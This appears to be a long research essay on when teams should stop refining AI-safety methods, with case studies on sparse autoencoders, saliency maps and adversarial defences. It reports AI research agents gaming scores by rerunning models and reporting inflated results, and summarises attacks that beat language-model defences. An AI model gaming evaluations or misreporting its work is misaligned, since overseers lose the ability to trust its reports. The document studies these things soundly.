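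*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) traces this tolerance to Lakatos's view that there is no "instant rationality" and that only hindsight shows which programmes deserved to survive. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard rules nothing out, since a researcher can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?"

Branahl adds a category for programmes that have stalled without degenerating. Such a programme has gone too long without empirical progress, but it has no better rival, is too important to drop, and is held back by an outside limit rather than a mistake in its assumptions. Researchers who lack a model that lies of its own accord are in roughly this position. Waiting for newer models may help them, but it won't help a team whose labels cannot separate truth from the prescribed answer. Branahl sets no general time limit, and the most conservative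 suggestion, the remaining lifetime of the people who proposed the theory, is little use for planning a project. Lakatos's distinction between predicting results and explaining them afterwards is more practical. A team can predict how each refinement will perform on data not used to design it, and grow more suspicious each time it has to explain away a wrong prediction.

Even if each researcher has good reason to quit, a field may suffer when they all quit at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, always use the one that currently looks better, and share their results. When everyone saw everyone else's results immediately, a few unlucky experiments could lead the whole group to drop the better method, after which nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Groups that shared less were slower but more often right. Rosenstock,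 Bruner and O'Connor later found that this advantage is mostly limited to hard problems, where researchers are few, experiments are small and the methods are nearly equally good. Early alignment research may well meet these conditions.

Suppose a good method has a 20% chance of failing its first test. If five teams all rely on one test, they all drop the method 20% of the time. If each team runs its own independent test, all five drop it only 0.03% of the time. This benefit disappears if the teams share a flawed dataset, because their tests then fail together, and adding teams cannot close a structural gap.

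John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worries that people quit hard problems more often than easy ones. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two newcomers who spend a few months on research. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small results, and keeps his funding. If 50 researchers start on each kind of problem, and 80% leave the hard one and 20% leave the easy one each year, then after two years 2 remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one.

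Wentworth accepts that selection would work this way even if the easier problems were the right ones. In the essay, he assumes that they are mostly the wrong ones. He still identifies a real danger in time limits, since a rule that requires visible progress will stop Alice and not Bob. Google DeepMind's requirement that success on a proxy task should change one's mind about the real goal is a partial safeguard, because Bob would have to explain how his results relate to that goal. It does little for Alice, who may have no good proxy task.

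### Quitting too late and quitting too early

A team that continues too long wastes time and money, and may deploy a monitor that doesn't measure what the team thinks it does. These problems tend to become visible, but if a team gives up too early on a method that would have worked, it usually never finds out. This difference is a reason to record why a project ended, so that someone can check later whether the reason still holds.

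Money already spent should not count in the decision, even if stopping would mean it was wasted. In the Bayesian example, the team has paid for eight refinements, but only the cost and prospects of the ninth matter. The eight failures are evidence about those prospects, and tools built along the way count if they make the ninth refinement cheaper.

Publication incentives also favour continuing. A small improvement can be enough for a paper, while a report that eight refinements failed is harder to publish. Suppose four teams each see two independent failures and don't report them. Each team would put the probability of a structural gap at 40%, but they would put it at 72% if they pooled their results. Steinhardt thinks negative results should mostly go unpublished unless they explain what went wrong, because readers learn so little from a failure alone. But a short record of what a team tried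 would let others pool the evidence, even without an explanation.

Reports of this kind may be getting rarer. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, though the timing alone does not show that ChatGPT was the cause. In the same research, scientists judged ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and no model spontaneously proposed that an effect was absent. The claim that a refinement will not help is a hypothesis of that kind.

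### When AI agents do the refining

AI agents now do enough research to change these calculations. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a small METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used AI to speed up a training script. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

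*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is the most relevant study for alignment. Teams of five agents developed training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for up to 48 hours each. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents never saw. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though the researchers had no chance to refine theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

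Lower costs justify more persistence, but the limit on attempts rises by a smaller factor than the cost falls. In the Bayesian example, the team stops after eight independent failures. If each refinement costs 37.5 times less, the ratio of those hourly rates, the team should stop after 26. The limit rises so little because each failure lowers the chance that the next refinement will work. If a refinement takes ten hours and a person also spends one hour checking it, the cost falls only about eightfold and the limit is 19. Computing costs would lower the limit further.

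Agents' failures are also far from independent. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used preference optimization. If all of them had failed, a hundred attempts might have given only as much evidence as one or two independent ones. On two problems, the agents did switch to another kind of training when it worked better. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. Scores on the target benchmarks were as good or better, while results in open-ended audits improved for one problem and worsened for the other. Requiring novelty may therefore give a team more independent attempts.

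Lucky scores become more common when attempts are easy to make. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a random error of two points, the highest-scoring one will appear about five points better than average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with the researchers. Agents sometimes exploit it. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same model to try to get a better score.

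Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, saw the same behaviour in a harder test at the research group Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the published gain and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported inflated results, so people had to check everything.

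A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper. It began to implement the published technique, but gave up after several negative experiments and submitted something else. The technique was known to work, so the model clearly stopped too early. This is only one case, but it shows why a team shouldn't treat an agent's decision to drop an approach as evidence that the approach is bad.

Epoch AI's November study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also gives reasons for keeping the decision with people. It found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble recognizing the most important findings, and rated their own work above better work by people.

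Agents may be more useful for checking results than for refining methods. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part, 20 publicly corrected their own findings before publishing them. One good diagnostic test can be worth several failed refinements, so a team may gain more if agents repeat runs, build baselines and draw learning curves than if they try another hundred versions.

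Agents that make refinement easier also resemble a subsidy, which Ganglmair and colleagues compared with prizes for published proposals. Subsidies produced more output in their simulations, but prizes did better once Ganglmair's team counted the time authors spent developing bad ideas. Agents could likewise produce many improvements on a benchmark that no longer tracks the target well. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied had good benchmarks, and the researchers caution that their results may not extend to problems where success is hard to measure.

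### A rule that a team could adopt

The numbers below come from the examples above, and each team should substitute its own.

1. Before the first experiment, the team writes down its target, its tolerance, the smallest gain that matters and the refinements that the rule covers. It also records its probability that the gap is structural, the chance that each refinement would work if it is not, and the value of success relative to the cost of one refinement.
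2. The team spends a day looking for a case in which the method scores perfectly but misses the target. If it finds one that the method could actually learn, and no listed refinement excludes it, the team stops.
3. The team does the work with the highest failure rate first. Exploration without a proxy task ends after two weeks, with at most one extension of two more.
4. After each failure, the team notes the suspected cause. Someone outside the project counts the failures, treating those with the same cause as one.
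5. After three counted failures, the team pauses refinement to draw a learning curve, substitute components and run a baseline that cannot have learned the target.
6. The team stops if every plausible estimate of the error floor is above the tolerance, or if the next refinement's chance of success times its value is less than its cost. Past spending does not enter the calculation.
7. Agents describe each method before they see its score. The team counts kinds of method and not runs, and scores the winner once on a test that nobody has used for selection. A person makes the decision to stop.
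8. When it stops, the team circulates a list of what it tried and why it thinks each attempt failed. The decision applies only to the listed refinements. If it rests on failures alone and no other group is pursuing the method, one member may continue for a fixed period.
9. The team reopens the work if new labels separate the target from a rival concept, if someone finds an error in a test that led to the decision, or if newer models have an ability that the method lacked. It also does so if costs fall far enough to make the next refinement worthwhile. If the decision rested on failures alone, the failure of two other approaches to the same problem is a further reason to reopen it. Someone checks these conditions every six months and spends no more than a day on it.

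## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after spending most of the previous year on it. The team published its reasons, other researchers disputed some of them, and later experiments tested others. Readers can therefore judge the decision both by what the team knew at the time and by what has come out since.

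### What researchers hoped for

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could break a small model's activations into directions that were much easier to understand. Google DeepMind's researchers took up SAEs because the method might lead to an interpretable representation of any activation. That would have let researchers look up which concepts a model was using instead of building a new probe for every question.

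Researchers did not know the model's true concepts, so they counted a new design as progress if it reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, or if the language model predicted text better from the reconstructed activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists six new or revised designs that appeared in about three months, between 26 April and 31 July 2024.

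Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later called these metrics "pretty mediocre". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalled learning little in the first half of 2024.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team then looked for a task that people outside interpretability already cared about. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, and published their findings in 2025 as *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*.

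They expected SAEs to have an advantage when conditions differed from those in training. An ordinary linear probe, which they call dense because it uses every number in the activation vector, can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable features should be less likely to do so.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, which are pieces of text meant to get a model to comply. They also put alarming text inside innocent requests, such as asking how many words the text contained. The test under changed conditions used other prompt collections, two jailbreaks not used in training, and two new kinds of innocent request. In total, there were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850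 prompts for the changed conditions.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 under changed conditions. A probe using one SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the dense probe under changed conditions, where the researchers had predicted it would be better.

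The researchers tried to repair the SAEs before drawing a conclusion. The original SAEs had been trained on general text that included no replies from the chat model, so the researchers fine-tuned them on chat conversations. This closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and retraining from scratch on chat data did about as well. Resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, or adding prompts from the probing task, did not clearly improve the results further.

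In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. Its score was 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar held-out prompts, but 0.048 lower under changed conditions, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. This probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so the limit on features cannot explain the drop. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

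The test had two weaknesses. The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE could have beaten it by a meaningful amount, although the team would have counted a close result from a different kind of probe in the SAEs' favour. The SAEs had also helped to improve the data used for the dense probe. While looking through the SAE features, the researchers noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks.

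It is also unclear why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. Or it may have represented accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, leaving a sparse probe no basis for favoring the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes, and became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on this task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs find real features, but better evidence about which method to use for catching harmful requests.

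### The same question on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAEs would help someone who already has good probing methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of standard probe, chose the best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. This procedure stops researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test.

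With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in four harder regimes:

- **Scarce data**, with as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes**, with as few as 5% of examples in one class.
- **Wrong labels**, with up to half of them flipped at random.
- **Changed conditions**, on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples.

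In the last two regimes the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes had no average advantage in any regime. In one failure under changed conditions, an SAE feature for mentions of living rooms fell from an AUROC of 0.99 on the original text to 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

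Earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes in that comparison used only the last token. When they also used the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they worked harder on the baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

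They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual metric, improved over that period, but probing scores rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant.

### Why one result was not enough

Smith and colleagues called their own findings "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best, so any single failure might have come from a poor choice of task. Similar results from other groups persuaded them to pivot. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAEs gave no advantage in probing. Farrell, Lau and Conmy had found SAEs less effective than simpler methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had found them worse at steering a model's behaviour than prompting or simple differences between activations. SAEs had beaten fair baselines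 mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Smith's team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods.

To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that SAEs are a major advance, and that a major advance would beat the baselines on 60% of sensible tasks while a lesser method would do so on 15%. One failure would lower the chance that SAEs are a major advance from 50% to 32%, which is hardly decisive. Four independent failures would lower it to 5%.

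The four failures were not fully independent, however. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the 113-dataset study, and Conmy belongs to the DeepMind team. Both probing studies used the same set of SAEs, which Google DeepMind had trained. If the four results count as only two independent ones, the chance falls to 18%, which is still low enough to matter to a team choosing between projects.

### What the team decided

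The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs "for the moment". It moved to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs and that they were unlikely to transform interpretability soon.

Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool and did not conclude that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second large set of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2. Smith and colleagues declined to predict which flaws would last, because "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". They advised others to spend less time on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on learning what holds SAEs back in practical tasks. They said they would consider returning to SAE research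 for a particularly promising direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

The decision therefore rested on expected value, with no proof that the gap was structural. In its December 2025 account, the team likewise explains that SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. It admits to "significant tactical errors" in 2024. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks to measure SAEs early on, and doubts it could have reached a confident conclusion without such tasks. It also says that the approximation error of SAEs and related methods "shows no signs of going away", which is consistent with the floor in the scaling curves.

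The team could have run the harmful-intent test before 2025. It used a few thousand prompts and a linear probe, and the original SAEs had been public since August 2024. A cruder version on a smaller model would have been possible even earlier. The team would have learned more from that test, even from a loss, than from another small gain in reconstruction.

### The case for full understanding

A few days after the December account appeared, Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of SAE scaling, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. The piece gives Gao's personal opinion.

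Gao likens the practical approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer did not know about. The comparison matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model that behaves well may be doing so only to avoid detection. Understanding should also stay useful for longer than a technique that works for unknown reasons, because it gives researchers some idea of when the technique will stop working.

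Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, but Gao thinks such work already has good tests of its own. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written description and see whether the model still performs well. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit (the components said to produce a behaviour) and see whether the behaviour remains. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

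Gao's main evidence is OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out other parts of the network. OpenAI's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about six channels and neurons. The model still shows the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value on general text.

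Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be sparse, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. The method cannot scale to the most capable models in its present form, but Gao hopes that small, fully understood models will show researchers how to interpret larger ones. A commenter on the post objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that settling for partial answers would make the ambitious programme much like the pragmatic one.

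Gao makes a good case that poor results from SAEs should not end the search for complete explanations. The argument is weaker support for continuing the kind of SAE research the DeepMind team had been doing, because its evidence comes from a different method. The team and Gao may also disagree less than their titles suggest, since the team describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not ask others to give it up.

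### A known flaw that a new loss reduced

Matryoshka SAEs are a more direct challenge to the team's pessimism. They address a flaw called absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a feature for female names. Once an SAE has a separate feature for "Lily", it can use one fewer active feature by switching off the general one whenever that name appears. The general feature then means "female names except Lily". Larger SAEs have more specialized features and so more of these exceptions.

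Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. For an SAE with 65,536 features, the main part of the loss is

loss = error(first 2,048) + error(first 6,144) + error(first 14,336) + error(first 30,720) + error(all 65,536)

If the general feature is among the first 2,048 and ignores "Lily", the first term increases, because no later feature is available to supply what is missing. Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, the standard design it builds on, on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active features per token. They measured absorption with features for the first letter of a word.

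| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the new design took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs are "not fundamental limitations, but rather artifacts of myopic training objectives". They have good evidence for this in the case of absorption, because adding features under the old loss made it worse and changing the loss removed most of it. But the new design is slightly worse at reconstruction, the field's usual measure, so a team that chose designs by that measure alone would have rejected it.

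The evidence that this makes SAEs more useful is weaker. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two tests of whether deleting a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both tests unreliable. At some settings, their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, and on one test a perfect set of features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so these doubts do not apply to the absorption result.

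Matryoshka SAEs were also among the eight designs whose probing scores Kantamneni and colleagues could not clearly separate. That comparison used dictionaries of about 16,000 features, where absorption may do less damage than in larger ones. Smith and colleagues knew of the Matryoshka work when they made their decision. They called it an optimistic sign and recommended more projects like it, in which researchers find the cause of a known flaw and check that a change reduces it.

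### Finding what nobody was looking for

In both probing studies, every method had labelled examples of the concept to detect. A researcher with such labels can train a linear probe and has little need for an SAE. SAEs may be most useful when nobody knows what to label, and probing tests provide almost no evidence about how useful they are in that situation.

Google DeepMind gives an example from research its team supervised. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, the researchers found features they had not been looking for, which seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Changing these features made the model invent answers where it would have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance on easy questions. The team also credits SAEs with helping researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

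The question marks in the harmful-intent data were a discovery of the same sort. Kantamneni and colleagues made another in a dataset of human and AI writing, where an SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They could reach the same conclusion without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. Kantamneni and Engels add that the SAE made this much easier, and that the ordinary probe might miss a pattern that was only second or third in importance.

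The DeepMind team accepts most of this. Nanda describes SAEs as "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but says that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew the concept they wanted. The usefulness of SAEs for discovery is a reason to keep using them. It is also a reason to keep improving them only if better SAEs lead to better discoveries, which neither probing study tested.

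### Evidence from 2026

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues give much the same practical advice in their October 2026 survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known. They find SAEs more compelling when a reusable set of features helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions. In one benchmark they review, on controlling which language a model answers in, directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and directions built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the choice of layer may account for part of the difference.

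Lamsiyah and colleagues also explain why published results conflict. Some favourable classification results came from comparisons with probes that saw only the last token. In another study, the gain from SAE-based sentiment circuits was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four questions that researchers often treat as one: whether an SAE recovers the underlying structure, whether the descriptions of its features are accurate, whether the model computes with those features, and whether they help with a task. The DeepMind test addressed the last question, so defenders of SAEs can fairly say it left the other three open.

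Chanin's audit helps explain why the field stayed with reconstruction for so long. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs three times each and checked which scores could tell them apart. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly could, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or something close to it. Researchers could therefore measure the wrong quantity precisely, but their measures of the right one were mostly noisy. The most reliable of the other scores came from the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. The noise affects both sides of the argument. Real improvements may have gone unnoticed, but a team that kept refining SAEs in 2025 would have struggled to tell whether it was succeeding.

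Results on whether SAEs find the right features have been mixed. Random baselines came close to trained SAEs on some scores, and standard SAEs learned the wrong directions even from simple artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that at least the second problem can be fixed. Its method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best feature strengths for each input separately during training. It then corrects strengths that the sparsity penalty has made too small, and discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

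ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, with up to 12,288 features, some of them much rarer than others. A related method had failed at about that size, but with far less training data. On four real vision and language models, the similarity of features between separate ConSDL training runs was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs and 1.9% higher than the best design. The similarity of feature strengths was 35.9% higher than the average and 13.3% higher than the best.

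Probing scores hardly changed. On the language model Pythia-160M, ConSDL's AUROC with one feature was 0.73, the same as the best SAEs, and with five features it was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the best. More consistent features may be no more useful, or probing may be too insensitive a test. On artificial data, Chanin found that almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy in one probing test, although the match between SAE features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tried it only on fairly small models.

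### Was it right to stop?

The decision was reasonable given what the team knew in 2025, and if anything late. SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods at probing, unlearning and steering. The obvious fix had closed only half the gap on the team's own task, and improving reconstruction had not clearly improved the probes. The team had other promising work, and many other researchers were still studying SAEs, so the method would still be tested if the team stopped. The team also said what might lead it to resume work on SAEs.

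The reasoning had gaps. The team did not publish a threshold set in advance for how useful SAEs had to be, so it had to judge what counted as "not useful enough" after seeing the results. It chose harmful intent because it expected SAEs to do well there, then began to doubt that expectation after they did not. The team was making a reversible choice about where a few researchers should spend their time, so these gaps are less serious than they would be if it had declared SAEs a dead end.

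The evidence since then supports the decision to pivot more strongly for known concepts, where simple probes and steering directions are still the better starting point. The team was also right to be cautious about which flaws would last. Absorption and disagreement between training runs both looked like deep problems, and both shrank when researchers changed how the features were learned. SAEs could therefore still be improved, but neither advance came from improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, which is the work the team most clearly advised against.

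The case for returning to SAEs now depends on whether better dictionaries help researchers discover things about a model. Researchers could repeat the hidden-goal exercise on a model with billions of parameters, giving separate groups a standard SAE, a ConSDL dictionary or only simpler tools. If the group with the better dictionary found the goal more often or much faster, the team would have a good reason to resume SAE research. If all the groups did equally well, improving the dictionary would be hard to justify even if its features were real.

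## Other long-pursued methods in machine-learning safety

The results of cutting back on SAE research are still coming in, but saliency maps, defences against adversarial examples, a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI safety via debate have longer records. In all four cases, researchers spent years on refinements before recognizing a problem that further refinement would not solve, and their responses varied considerably.

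### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind, which researchers applied to deep networks in 2013, shows the gradient, meaning how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, and over the next few years researchers found ways to make cleaner ones. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the network's calculation backwards. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, usually a black image:

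attribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient on the way from the baseline to the image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal often guided work on these maps. They tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

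Gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Integrated gradients fell in between, because its maps still looked like the original bird or digit, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original one.

The formula explains why those maps still looked right. A black pixel has the same value as the baseline, so its attribution is zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore keeps its outline even in a random network. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Someone who judged the maps by eye could easily mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognized a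 bird.

Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put more than one object in each picture and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and looked different in a random one. Passing is also weak evidence that a method explains the network. A map that showed the network's weights in scrambled order would change whenever the weights did, but would explain nothing. The tests are still easy enough to run on every new method, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did, and the random baselines for SAEs apply the same idea.

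### Why some attributions cannot answer the question

The randomization tests left open whether a better map could show how a model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, proved that a large class of methods cannot be relied on for this. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. Both have two properties that their users regard as strengths:

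- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the example be 1, and compare two models:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

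Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. A bank customer who read the attribution as advice to increase the feature would be right about only one of the models.

The theorem extends this to any number of features and to any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. For every test based on the attributions alone,

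specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present and specificity the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. Random guessing achieves equality, so no such test can guarantee anything better.

The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The baseline must include points outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the family of possible models must include functions with bends, like B. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the attributions for linear models are correct. The theorem also describes the worst case, and real training might never produce the models that cause the problem.

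Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

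They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs to see how its output changes. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, so this is practical only for narrow questions.

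*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about rankings of features. If two features are closely correlated, equally accurate models may rely on either one. A ranking faithful to each model then changes from one training run to the next, while a stable ranking must misdescribe some models or leave the two features tied. Averaging over many models gives a fair tie, but it no longer shows which feature a particular model uses.

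### Defences against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. Researchers described the problem in deep networks in 2013, and many proposed defences followed. A typical defence did well on its developers' tests, but most of the protection disappeared when other researchers designed a test with that defence in mind.

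Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, getting past six completely and a seventh in part. In 2020 a group led by Florian Tramèr got past thirteen more, even though the developers of those defences had tried to anticipate such attacks. In 2025 a group including Carlini and Tramèr tested twelve defences for language models. The developers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the group's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

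The cycle repeats because developers want to know how often the classifier is right under every allowed change to the input, but a test tries only some of those changes. Its score can therefore overestimate that figure but not underestimate it. Developers can raise the score by making harmful changes rarer or by making them harder for existing tests to find, and the score does not show which they did.

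### What classifiers learn to use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace much of the problem to the data. They argue that images contain what they call non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but can reverse when the image changes slightly.

Suppose an image has one obvious feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time, and 101 faint ones that each independently do so 60% of the time. A majority vote of the faint features is right about 98% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely mostly on them, even if a change too small to see could reverse them all. More training images of the same kind would only give it better estimates of how useful the faint features are.

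To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one classifier, labelled each image with the class that classifier wrongly chose, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary images, so it must have learned something predictive from the alterations. They also built a dataset containing mainly robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier with some resistance to adversarial examples.

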